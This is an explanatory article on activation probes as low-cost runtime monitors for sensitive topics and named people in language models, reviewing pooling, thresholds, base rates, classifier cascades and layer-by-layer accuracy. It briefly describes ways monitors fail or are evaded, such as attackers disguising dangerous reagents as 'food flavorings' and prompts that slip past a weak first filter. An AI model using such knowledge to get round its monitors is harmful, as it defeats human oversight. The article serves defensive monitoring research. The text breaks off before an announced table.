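# Early-layer probes as cheap runtime monitors for sensitive subject matter

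## How a probe reads what a model is processing

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing. On a language model, a probe might estimate whether a prompt concerns a particular person, a pathogen or a weapon, and it can do so before the model has written a word. Google DeepMind already uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The usual alternative, a text classifier, is a separate model that has to process the prompt or the answer from scratch.

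A detector that uses little compute is useful only if it is accurate enough for the job and still works when people phrase their requests differently. Probes' accuracy and robustness to rephrasing depend a good deal on what they have to detect and at what point they have to give a result.

The technique comes from research on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached simple classifiers, called probes, at many points inside trained networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because they measure the network without affecting it. In one network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe near the input got 94% of test images wrong, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the output. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones. The error falls because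 the network gradually rearranges the information into a form that a very simple classifier can use.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a second step then refines each vector separately (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *From Tokens to Layers*). The vectors that a layer produces are its activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token.

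An activation therefore describes a token in its context. The word "culture" starts out with the same vector in a text about opera and a text about bacteria, and the two vectors diverge as the layers mix in the preceding words. Attention only runs backwards, so the first word's activation contains nothing about what follows, while the last word's can reflect the entire prompt. The vectors are long, with between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers each in the four models that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied.

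A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it runs all the tokens of the prompt through every layer before producing its first output token. In the second, called decoding, it generates one token at a time, and each new token passes through the layers separately.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe computes one number from an activation vector h:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

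Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant offset. The product w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z = w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, so the score can serve as an estimated probability.

Suppose a model's activation for each token were only three numbers, and someone wanted a probe to detect text about disease agents. The training set is four tokens, each labeled 1 if it is on the subject and 0 if it is not. The activations here are invented, but the scores are calculated from them.

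| Token | Activation | Label | Score at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anthrax | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| spores | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| bread | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Tuesday | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

All the weights start at zero, so every token scores 0.5. At each step, the training procedure multiplies each token's activation by its error (its label minus its score) and adds the results to the weights. It also adds the sum of the errors to the offset. In the first step, the contributions from the second and third numbers cancel out because those numbers are equally common in both groups, so only the first weight changes, to 2. The score for "bread" stays at 0.5 because its first number is zero. The second step lowers that score by reducing the other two weights and the offset, which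 slightly worsens the scores of the two tokens that were already right. The weights are then about 2.3, −0.5 and −0.4, with an offset of −0.5. A real probe learns in much the same way, but from hundreds or thousands of examples and with thousands of weights.

A linear probe measures only how far the activation vector lies along one direction, w. As Tsatsos points out, a change at right angles to w does not affect the score. Even if a probe performs well, that does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. This hardly matters for a monitor, provided the information is there.

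A probe scores each token, so a monitor has to pool the scores to reach one verdict on the prompt. The obvious way is to take the mean. With a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the raw totals w·h + b, as long as the sigmoid comes last. The mean works badly when the relevant passage is short. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt resemble "anthrax" in the toy example and the other 990 resemble "Tuesday", the pooled score is 0.06, the same as if every token resembled "Tuesday". Taking the maximum gives 0.97, but a single stray token can then set off the alarm in a harmless text of any length. One compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest average.

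*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules for spotting conversations where a lot could go wrong for somebody. The plain mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, while a probe that looked only at the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum did almost as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, possibly because particular words are decisive there. The right rule therefore seems to depend on whether the evidence is in a few words or spread over the whole text, which a designer can't always know in advance.

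### Early in depth and early in time

"Early" can refer to a probe's depth or its timing. An early-layer probe reads roughly the first third of the model's layers. Prompt-stage detection means that the monitor decides from the prompt alone, before the model writes its first token. A probe on any layer, even the last, can do this because the whole prompt passes through all the layers before any output appears.

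Probes that classify prompts often read middle or later layers rather than early ones. McKenzie and colleagues searched for the layer that worked best and used layer 31 of 80. Tsatsos used the training data to choose the layer in a 28-layer model, and in seven of eight runs the chosen layer was about two thirds of the way up. Probes for harmful intent seem to work better in later layers. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of how jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) work inside models, the accuracy of probes for harmfulness ranged from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

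In principle, an early-layer probe can save computation during prefill if the server runs the whole prompt through the layers in one pass. A probe a third of the way up has its reading after about a third of the work, and the server could skip the rest. But servers commonly cut long prompts into chunks, typically of 256 or 512 tokens, and run each chunk through every layer before starting the next, as Lee and colleagues describe. A prompt of 8,192 tokens makes 16 chunks of 512. By the time the last chunk reaches that probe, the model has done roughly 96% of the work of reading the prompt, so an early-layer probe that needs the full text saves almost nothing compared with a deeper one.

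### Subject and harm

Subject detection means deciding what a text is about, whatever its purpose, while harm detection means deciding whether the text seeks or gives harmful help. For example, one prompt might ask how investigators traced the anthrax letters of 2001, and another might ask for instructions to produce the anthrax bacterium as a weapon. A perfect subject detector would flag both prompts, but a perfect harm detector would flag only the second.

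Some uses need subject detection. A company may have promised to keep a private person's details out of its model's answers, or may want to set aside all conversations about biology for closer study, and in both cases the detector should flag innocent prompts too. A general assistant that refuses dangerous requests needs harm detection, because blocking the whole subject would also shut out history students and vaccine researchers. Subject detection can still help such an assistant as a first filter, if a second check then picks out the harmful prompts from those it flags.

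Detecting harm is harder than detecting a topic, partly because what counts as harmful can change. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sort prompts into severe, dual-use and benign. They measure how often the model responds safely to the first two groups and how often it avoids needlessly refusing the third. OpenAI also trained the model with a stricter boundary for high-risk situations, which covers more of the dual-use prompts. A harm detector has to apply some such policy and may need retraining when the policy changes, even though the topics of the prompts stay the same.

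The other difficulty is that harmful and harmless prompts on one subject share most of their words. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect cyber-attack requests, used harmless prompts that superficially resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax data breach happened. Security experts had selected and labelled these prompts. Tsatsos measured how much harm probes rely on such resemblance. The training prompts came from a benchmark that uses alarming words in both classes, with "kill a Python process" labelled safe and "kill a person" unsafe. On held-out prompts from that benchmark, the probes did much better than a classifier that saw only the characters of the text. On prompts from another source, they flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A probe trained to detect harm may therefore be detecting something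 closer to an alarming subject.

### Thresholds and errors

The monitor flags a text when its score is above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts (or, for a subject detector, off-subject texts) that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of texts it should flag but doesn't. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

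Researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

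A good AUROC does not guarantee a working threshold. Tsatsos set the threshold at the point where each probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training benchmark. On toxic prompts from the other source, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34%, because those prompts received lower scores overall. AUROC also weights all false-positive rates equally, including rates that no operator would accept for blocking, such as flagging a third of all harmless traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore scored their detectors only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low end more weight.

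### When harmful requests are rare

A low false-positive rate matters because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in twelve is real. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Catching more of the harmful prompts barely helps, since a detector that caught all 100 at a 1% false-positive rate would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

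In general, if π is the share of harmful cases, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = π × (share caught) / [π × (share caught) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate)]

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expected that with many more false alarms, the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms.

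AUROC does not depend on how common harmful cases are, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise far more false alerts than true ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in the logs of AI agents. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but at its threshold, with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was about 8%, and ranged from 4% to 12% when only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious changed. The false-positive rate depends on the traffic as well as the detector, and a rate measured on easy test data can be much too low.

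### Escalating instead of blocking

Ten thousand false alarms would wrongly turn away 10,000 people if each flag led straight to a refusal, but would only require some extra computing if each led to a second check. Detectors that use little compute therefore usually escalate flagged cases instead of blocking them. In a cascade, such a detector checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that uses more compute. The best probe in the study by McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best language model they tried caught 55% using far more compute. They judged neither good enough to act on users directly, but thought the probe useful as a first filter with a much looser threshold.

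The more compute-intensive detector is usually a text classifier, and these differ in which text they read. A classifier that reads only the prompt can run at the same stage as a prompt-stage probe. An output classifier reads the model's answer, and an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. Exchange classifiers exist because the meaning of an answer can depend on the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who told a model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent without the prompt.

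In the million-prompt example, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate flags about 10,090 prompts. Suppose these go to a second classifier that needs more compute, and that also catches 90% and has a 1% false-positive rate. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, 81 true alarms remain against about 100 false ones, and the second classifier has run on only about 1% of the traffic. The real gain is likely to be smaller because the mistakes will be partly related. For example, a question about the history of anthrax production could easily mislead both. But the mistakes do not overlap entirely. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe and a language model together did better than either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two.

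Designs differ in which prompts they treat as doubtful and send to the second classifier. Some send every prompt that scores above a low threshold and let the rest through. Others use two thresholds, accept the probe's verdict at both extremes, and send only the prompts in between. Either way, the misses from the two stages add up. In the example, the cascade misses 19 of the 100 harmful prompts, while the first detector alone missed 10. Operators can compensate by lowering the first threshold and sending more prompts to the second classifier. Deliberate evasion is harder to counter this way, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note, because a prompt that the weak first stage scores as clearly harmless never reaches the strong one.

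## What a model's early layers reveal about a text's subject

A probe can use only what the model has computed by the layer the probe reads. Whether an early-layer probe can tell what a text is about therefore depends on how much the model has computed in the first third of its layers. Studies of language models suggest that the first few layers join word pieces into words and names, the next ones add stored facts about the thing named, and the middle layers represent meaning in a form that different wordings and languages largely share. These stages overlap, and their depth varies from model to model.

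### From word pieces to names

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, keep common words whole and split rare ones. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Many names of pathogens, chemicals and private people are rare, so a probe at the input often has only fragments of the words that matter most.

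Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) traced how word pieces become words inside Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, in *From Tokens to Words*. They gave it 10,000 real words and a matching set of nonwords, made by shuffling the pieces of the real ones. At each layer, they used a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by the activation of the last piece. Its accuracy was barely above chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. The second-to-last piece gave only 61%, so the model seems to assemble a word at its final piece.

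A model could tell words from nonwords without identifying the particular word, so Kaplan and colleagues tested identification by copying the activation of a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer. When the researchers cut common words into unusual pieces, more than 80% could be matched to the original word at the best layer, compared with about 40% when the word contained a typo. Both peaks came around layer 15, so a probe in the first third of the model would probably recognize even fewer misspelled words.

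Llama 2 7B starts assembling words from their pieces almost immediately. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located this assembly by copying intermediate results from one run of the model into another. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". The researchers took the output of the second layer's attention step at "or" in the "poor" run and inserted it into the "error" run, which shifted the activation near the model's output toward "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction, more than replacing any other single component.

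In twelve models, the assembly took place mostly within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The number of layers depended on how the model encodes word order, not on its size. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, needed one to five layers. Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that the tokenizer also has as single tokens, which leaves out most rare names, but names seem to go through a similar process. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports that in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last token of a multi-token word or name loses information about the individual tokens, and interprets this as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a single item. Words should therefore usually be whole by the time an early-layer probe reads them, though the rarest names may be an exception.

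### Facts about the thing named

A whole name helps a probe only if the name appeared in the probe's training data or the activation also contains information about the person or thing named. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that models add such information. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts like "Elvis Presley played the" that the model completed correctly. At each layer, they found the 50 vocabulary tokens that best matched the activation at the name's last token and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the person or thing named.

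This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of a name's input vectors. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the activation for "Joe Montana" matched "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

To find out where the facts came from, the researchers switched off parts of GPT-2. The step after attention in each layer is a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Switching off the early MLP steps, ten layers at a time, cut the share of related tokens by about 88% on average, while switching off attention steps cut it by less than 30%. In Qwen-based models, however, early attention steps contribute more than MLP steps to factual recall, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). This difference hardly matters for a probe, because the recall still involves early layers and the last token of the name.

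If a model attaches similar facts to two pathogens, a probe trained on prompts about one might recognize the other, which a keyword list could not do. But the share of related tokens was still rising well past the first third of the layers, so an early-layer probe gets only some of the facts. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the measurement is only approximate in early layers. The facts collect at the end of a name, so they don't help when a prompt identifies a person only by description.

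### Meaning shared across languages

A probe trained on English prompts is probably less likely to work on Polish or Chinese ones if it reads early layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compared activations for English and Polish text in OLMo-3-7B and found the closest match in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. It measured how many nearest neighbors a sentence and its translation share among the other sentences.

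Models can share representations between languages even when English does not dominate the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Sharing between languages peaked in layers 5 and 6, while the early and late layers were more language-specific. Similar activations do not prove that a model uses them interchangeably, but there is also causal evidence. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment that demonstrated a language-independent concept space by copying activations for a concept from prompts in one language into prompts in another.

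The boundaries are not sharp. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that these features are represented "Everywhere". In the other direction, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that even the first layer sometimes aligns languages. Names may be a partial exception to the rule about early layers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) cites a finding that models attach facts to a name in much the same way in every language, although retrieving a particular fact depends on the language. A probe trained on English would probably miss more in other languages if it read an early layer rather than a middle one, but these papers did not test monitors.

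### Accuracy layer by layer

Training the same classifier at every layer and comparing the scores shows directly what early layers are good for. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) does this with four small decoders, which generate text, and four small encoders, which read a text in both directions and turn it into vectors for uses such as search.

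Three of their test sets came from PolyGuard, a benchmark of prompts that are safe or unsafe under the rules of a particular field, such as human resources. Another set mixed jailbreaks with benign prompts. The last, ToxiGen, contains machine-written hate speech that is often subtle or disguised. For each set, the researchers trained on 500 prompts, half of them unsafe, and tested on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B, a decoder with 28 layers. Layer 0 is the input, before any processing.

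| Test set | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Education | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Social media | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ToxiGen | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

At layer 9, about a third of the way through the model, every score is within 0.03 of its peak. Ermellino and colleagues define a plateau as all layers scoring within 0.015 of the best one. By that standard, scores level off at about layer 8 for human resources and layer 12 for ToxiGen, with the other sets in between.

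Qwen2 1.5B also has 28 layers, but its scores level off later. On ToxiGen, it scored 0.74 at layer 9 and did not reach 0.81 until layer 17. On social media, it scored 0.81 at layer 9 and 0.87 at layer 16. An operator therefore can't assume that the first third of the layers is enough for every model.

The researchers also trained probes for 16 languages other than English and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of unsafe prompts caught. With Llama 3.2 3B, F1 ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German. Each probe was for one language, so these scores do not show how well an English probe would work on Arabic prompts.

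Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained a single probe on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, instead of one per layer. The probe learned how much weight to give each layer. On toxic prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, it gave above-average weight to layers 17 to 28. On harmless prompts, it gave most of the weight to the last two layers and a little to the input.

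The weights don't show how accurate a probe would be if it had only the early layers, even though they look like evidence against those layers. Neighboring layers contain much of the same information, so a probe can shift weight between them without losing much accuracy. The formula also prevents the probe from ignoring any layer. It squeezes each layer's score into the range from −1 to 1 before turning the scores into weights, so no layer can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another.

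The study shows that a probe works better when it is selective about which tokens and layers it reads. A probe that simply pooled all tokens and layers had an F1 of 0.74 on ToxicChat, against 0.80 with learned weights and 0.85 with a larger attention-based probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro changed the weighting of tokens and layers together, so the gain from choosing layers alone is unknown.

Other sweeps gave mixed results on how much depth matters. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy throughout Llama 3.1 8B for a range of harm categories, except for a dip at layer 2. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes detected whether an AI agent had been exposed to instructions planted in the material it was reading. Their AUROC varied little with depth, staying between 0.948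 and 0.972 at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24. But depth mattered a good deal for the harm probes in *NeuroBreak*, which used a data set with added attacks that may have made the harmful prompts harder to recognize from their words.

High accuracy at every layer can also mean that the test is easy. The probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* averaged 90% on test prompts from the same source as the training data, but 65% on prompts from other sources.

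### Whether shallow probes only read words

A probe at layer 3 that detects prompts about anthrax may simply be detecting the word "anthrax". In that case, a program that searches the text for the word would work as well, without needing access to the model's activations.

At the input, this is a matter of arithmetic. In a model like Llama, the vector for each token there depends only on which token it is. If a linear probe averages these vectors over the prompt, its total before adding the offset is

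w·h̄ = Σ (n / N) × (w·e)

where h̄ is the average vector, N is the number of tokens in the prompt, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For each vocabulary token, n is the number of times it occurs and e is its input vector. The probe gives every token a fixed weight, w·e, and adds up the weights. That makes it a bag-of-words classifier, one that ignores word order and context. It has one advantage over counting words, which is that words with similar vectors get similar weights, so it may recognize a relevant word that was missing from the training data.

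The usual text-only comparison is a classifier based on TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a prompt by the logarithm of (number of training prompts / number of training prompts containing the word). If "anthrax" occurs twice in a prompt and appears in 10 of 10,000 training prompts, its value is 2 × ln(1,000), or about 13.8. If "the" occurs five times in the prompt and appears in 9,900 of the training prompts, its value is about 0.05. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each word.

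*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats the best text-only baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies a stricter rule in one test, requiring probes at each layer to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

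Neither of the two main layer studies made this comparison. Meyoyan and Del Corro compared their probes with guard models and with a classifier that reads the model's output scores. Ermellino and colleagues also compared their probes with guard models, but the probes were trained on 500 examples from each benchmark, while the guard models had no training on those benchmarks.

However, the sweep by Ermellino and colleagues includes something close to a word baseline. One of their encoders was BERT, whose input vectors each depend only on the token and its position. A classifier on those vectors scored 0.98 on human resources and 0.97 on education, and none of BERT's twelve layers did better on either. The same input vectors gave scores of 0.90 on social media, 0.91 on jailbreaks and 0.73 on ToxiGen.

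Llama's probes scored close to chance at the input, probably because they read a single token there, such as the last one, whose vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Most of the steep rise over the next few layers could then come from attention carrying information about the other words to that token. By layer 9, Llama only roughly matched BERT's raw word vectors on the three PolyGuard sets and on jailbreaks, and its peak was 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On ToxiGen, where harmful texts often lack telltale words, its peak was 0.10 higher. Llama and BERT are different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the early accuracy on the easier sets comes from vocabulary.

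In *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*, Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas (2024) trained a classifier at each layer of Llama 2 7B to detect attack prompts, using activations averaged over the whole prompt. When the attacks and the harmless prompts came from unrelated data sets, the classifier was almost perfect at the input. In WildJailbreak, both groups use role-play and resemble each other in style and topic, so their wording overlaps, and the earliest layers were no better than the words alone. Accuracy was 73% at the input and 69% to 72% in the first four layers, then reached 83% at layer 10 and about 87% in the middle of the model.

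Probes at greater depths have done better against text-only classifiers. On the benchmark with alarming words in both classes, Tsatsos's probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64, so the probe for one of the four models was barely better than the text-only classifier. Tsatsos also cites a study in which word-count classifiers matched the probes. McKenzie and colleagues found that a TF-IDF classifier was significantly worse than their attention-based probe at recognizing high-stakes conversations. The probes read layers between 39% and more than 80% of the way up, so none of these results is about early layers.

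The most relevant comparison is *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which does not deal with a sensitive subject. It trained probes to predict whether a request requires outside information, some calculation or reasoning, or an action such as a booking. The probes used the activation of the prompt's last token, before the model wrote anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for predicting calculation or reasoning was layer 7 of 32, with 97% accuracy. The best layer was 14 for outside information and 16 for actions.

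Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One asked how many cables were listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request contains the number. On these requests, the probes in all four models beat the best text-based classifier, which used either words or the vectors of a separate sentence encoder, by 20 to 24 percentage points. So activations in the first half of a model can contain much more than the presence of particular words. However, they combined the three questions in this result, so it does not show how much the layer 7 probe contributed.

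A probe that responds to individual words can still be useful for detecting a subject, since most people who ask about anthrax will write "anthrax". But a word-based filter can detect those words too, so an early-layer probe is worth having only if it also catches prompts that such a filter misses. It could do so by joining odd fragments into a word, using facts associated with an unfamiliar name, or distinguishing "culture" in the bacterial sense from "culture" in the sense of the arts. Research on how models process text at different depths makes all three plausible, but none of the layer sweeps tested them with a sensitive subject.

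### What small open models say about frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, because probes need access to activations, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not give outsiders. Some findings seem likely to carry over to those models. For example, word assembly took a similar number of layers in models of different sizes, so in a much deeper model it should finish within a small fraction of the layers.

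The sweep by Ermellino and colleagues hints that the same may be true of classification. Llama 3.2 also comes in a 1-billion-parameter version with 16 layers. Layer 9 is more than halfway up that model but a third of the way up the 3B model, yet the two models' scores at layer 9 differ by no more than 0.01 on all five test sets. In this family, accuracy seems to depend on the number of layers the text has passed through, not their share of the model. If that held for larger models, a third of an 80-layer model would be more than enough for tests like these.

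Two related models are weak evidence for such a rule, and Qwen2 1.5B plateaus later, which shows that families differ. The layers that Tsatsos selected as best are also evidence against the rule, since they were around layer 17 or 18 in the two smaller models but around 40 and 43 in the larger ones, which have 48 and 64 layers. However, an earlier, somewhat worse layer could be adequate for a monitor that only has to pass suspicious prompts to a second check.

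It is also unclear whether a more capable model makes a probe more accurate. Meyoyan and Del Corro expect it to, but when they tried their best probe on two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they got F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.84, about the same as with Llama 3.2 3B. Those models use only 3 to 4 billion of their parameters for each token, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that use many times more. Developers can settle this by testing their own models, and Anthropic has measured how a probe's accuracy on Claude changes with the number of layers it reads.

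## Detecting named people and personal data

A company that has promised to keep one person's details out of its model's answers needs to detect when that person is the subject. There is good evidence that activations distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't, and personal data from other text. The evidence that a probe could identify one individual is weaker, especially when a prompt describes the person without naming them.

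### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched language models for internal signs that a name is familiar. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, asking for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

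Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and most of the coefficients a are zero on any given token. A feature's coefficient is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a cutoff, much like a linear probe's score, so a feature can serve as a probe without being trained for that purpose.

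The researchers scored every feature at the last token of the name, where early layers assemble it:

separation = (share of unknown names on which the feature is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For features that detect known names, the score is the known rate minus the unknown rate. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. Features in earlier layers were weaker and tended to work for only some kinds of name. Layer 9 is about 35% of the way through the model, just past the limit for an early-layer probe, so a much shallower probe would get a poorer signal.

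The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names were active less often.

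To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of name, and preventing the model from writing in that direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced them slightly. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, but made up facts about him when the feature was added. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so the tests are better evidence that these features can control refusals than of how much they normally do.

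*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, but when the researchers boosted the familiar-name features, it picked a sport seemingly at random.

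### Recognizing a name and identifying a person

The familiarity feature is active for Michael Jordan, LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", so it can't show which of them a prompt concerns. The unknown-name feature can't single out a private individual who needs protection either, because it would also be active for most other private individuals and for invented people. It might be a rough sign that a prompt concerns somebody obscure.

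A model may lack the facts needed to answer a question about a person even when the name is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave a famous paper that he did not write. Several familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

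Some features correspond to one person. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet, including one for the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Anthropic described such features as responding to a person's name or description in many languages, and to images. This is close to what a monitor for a particular person needs, but the features came from a middle layer rather than an early one. Franklin is also famous, and a private person who hardly appears in the training data is unlikely to have their own feature.

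A company could instead train a probe on enough labeled prompts about the person to cover the ways people might ask. If the model has no facts about that person, the probe would have to rely on the name and whatever else the prompt says about them. It could still separate two people called David Mayer if one usually comes up in questions about history and the other in questions about a school. None of the experiments here tested this.

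### Flagging invented names during generation

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also trained linear probes to flag made-up names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them. To get labels, they had models write long answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or other detail and mark whether it found support. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%. On passages with planted errors, the labeling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

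The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, which is suitable because the error may be in only one part, such as the last digits of a date. The table gives results on long factual answers. "Semantic entropy" is an alternative method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers, which can change the model's output.

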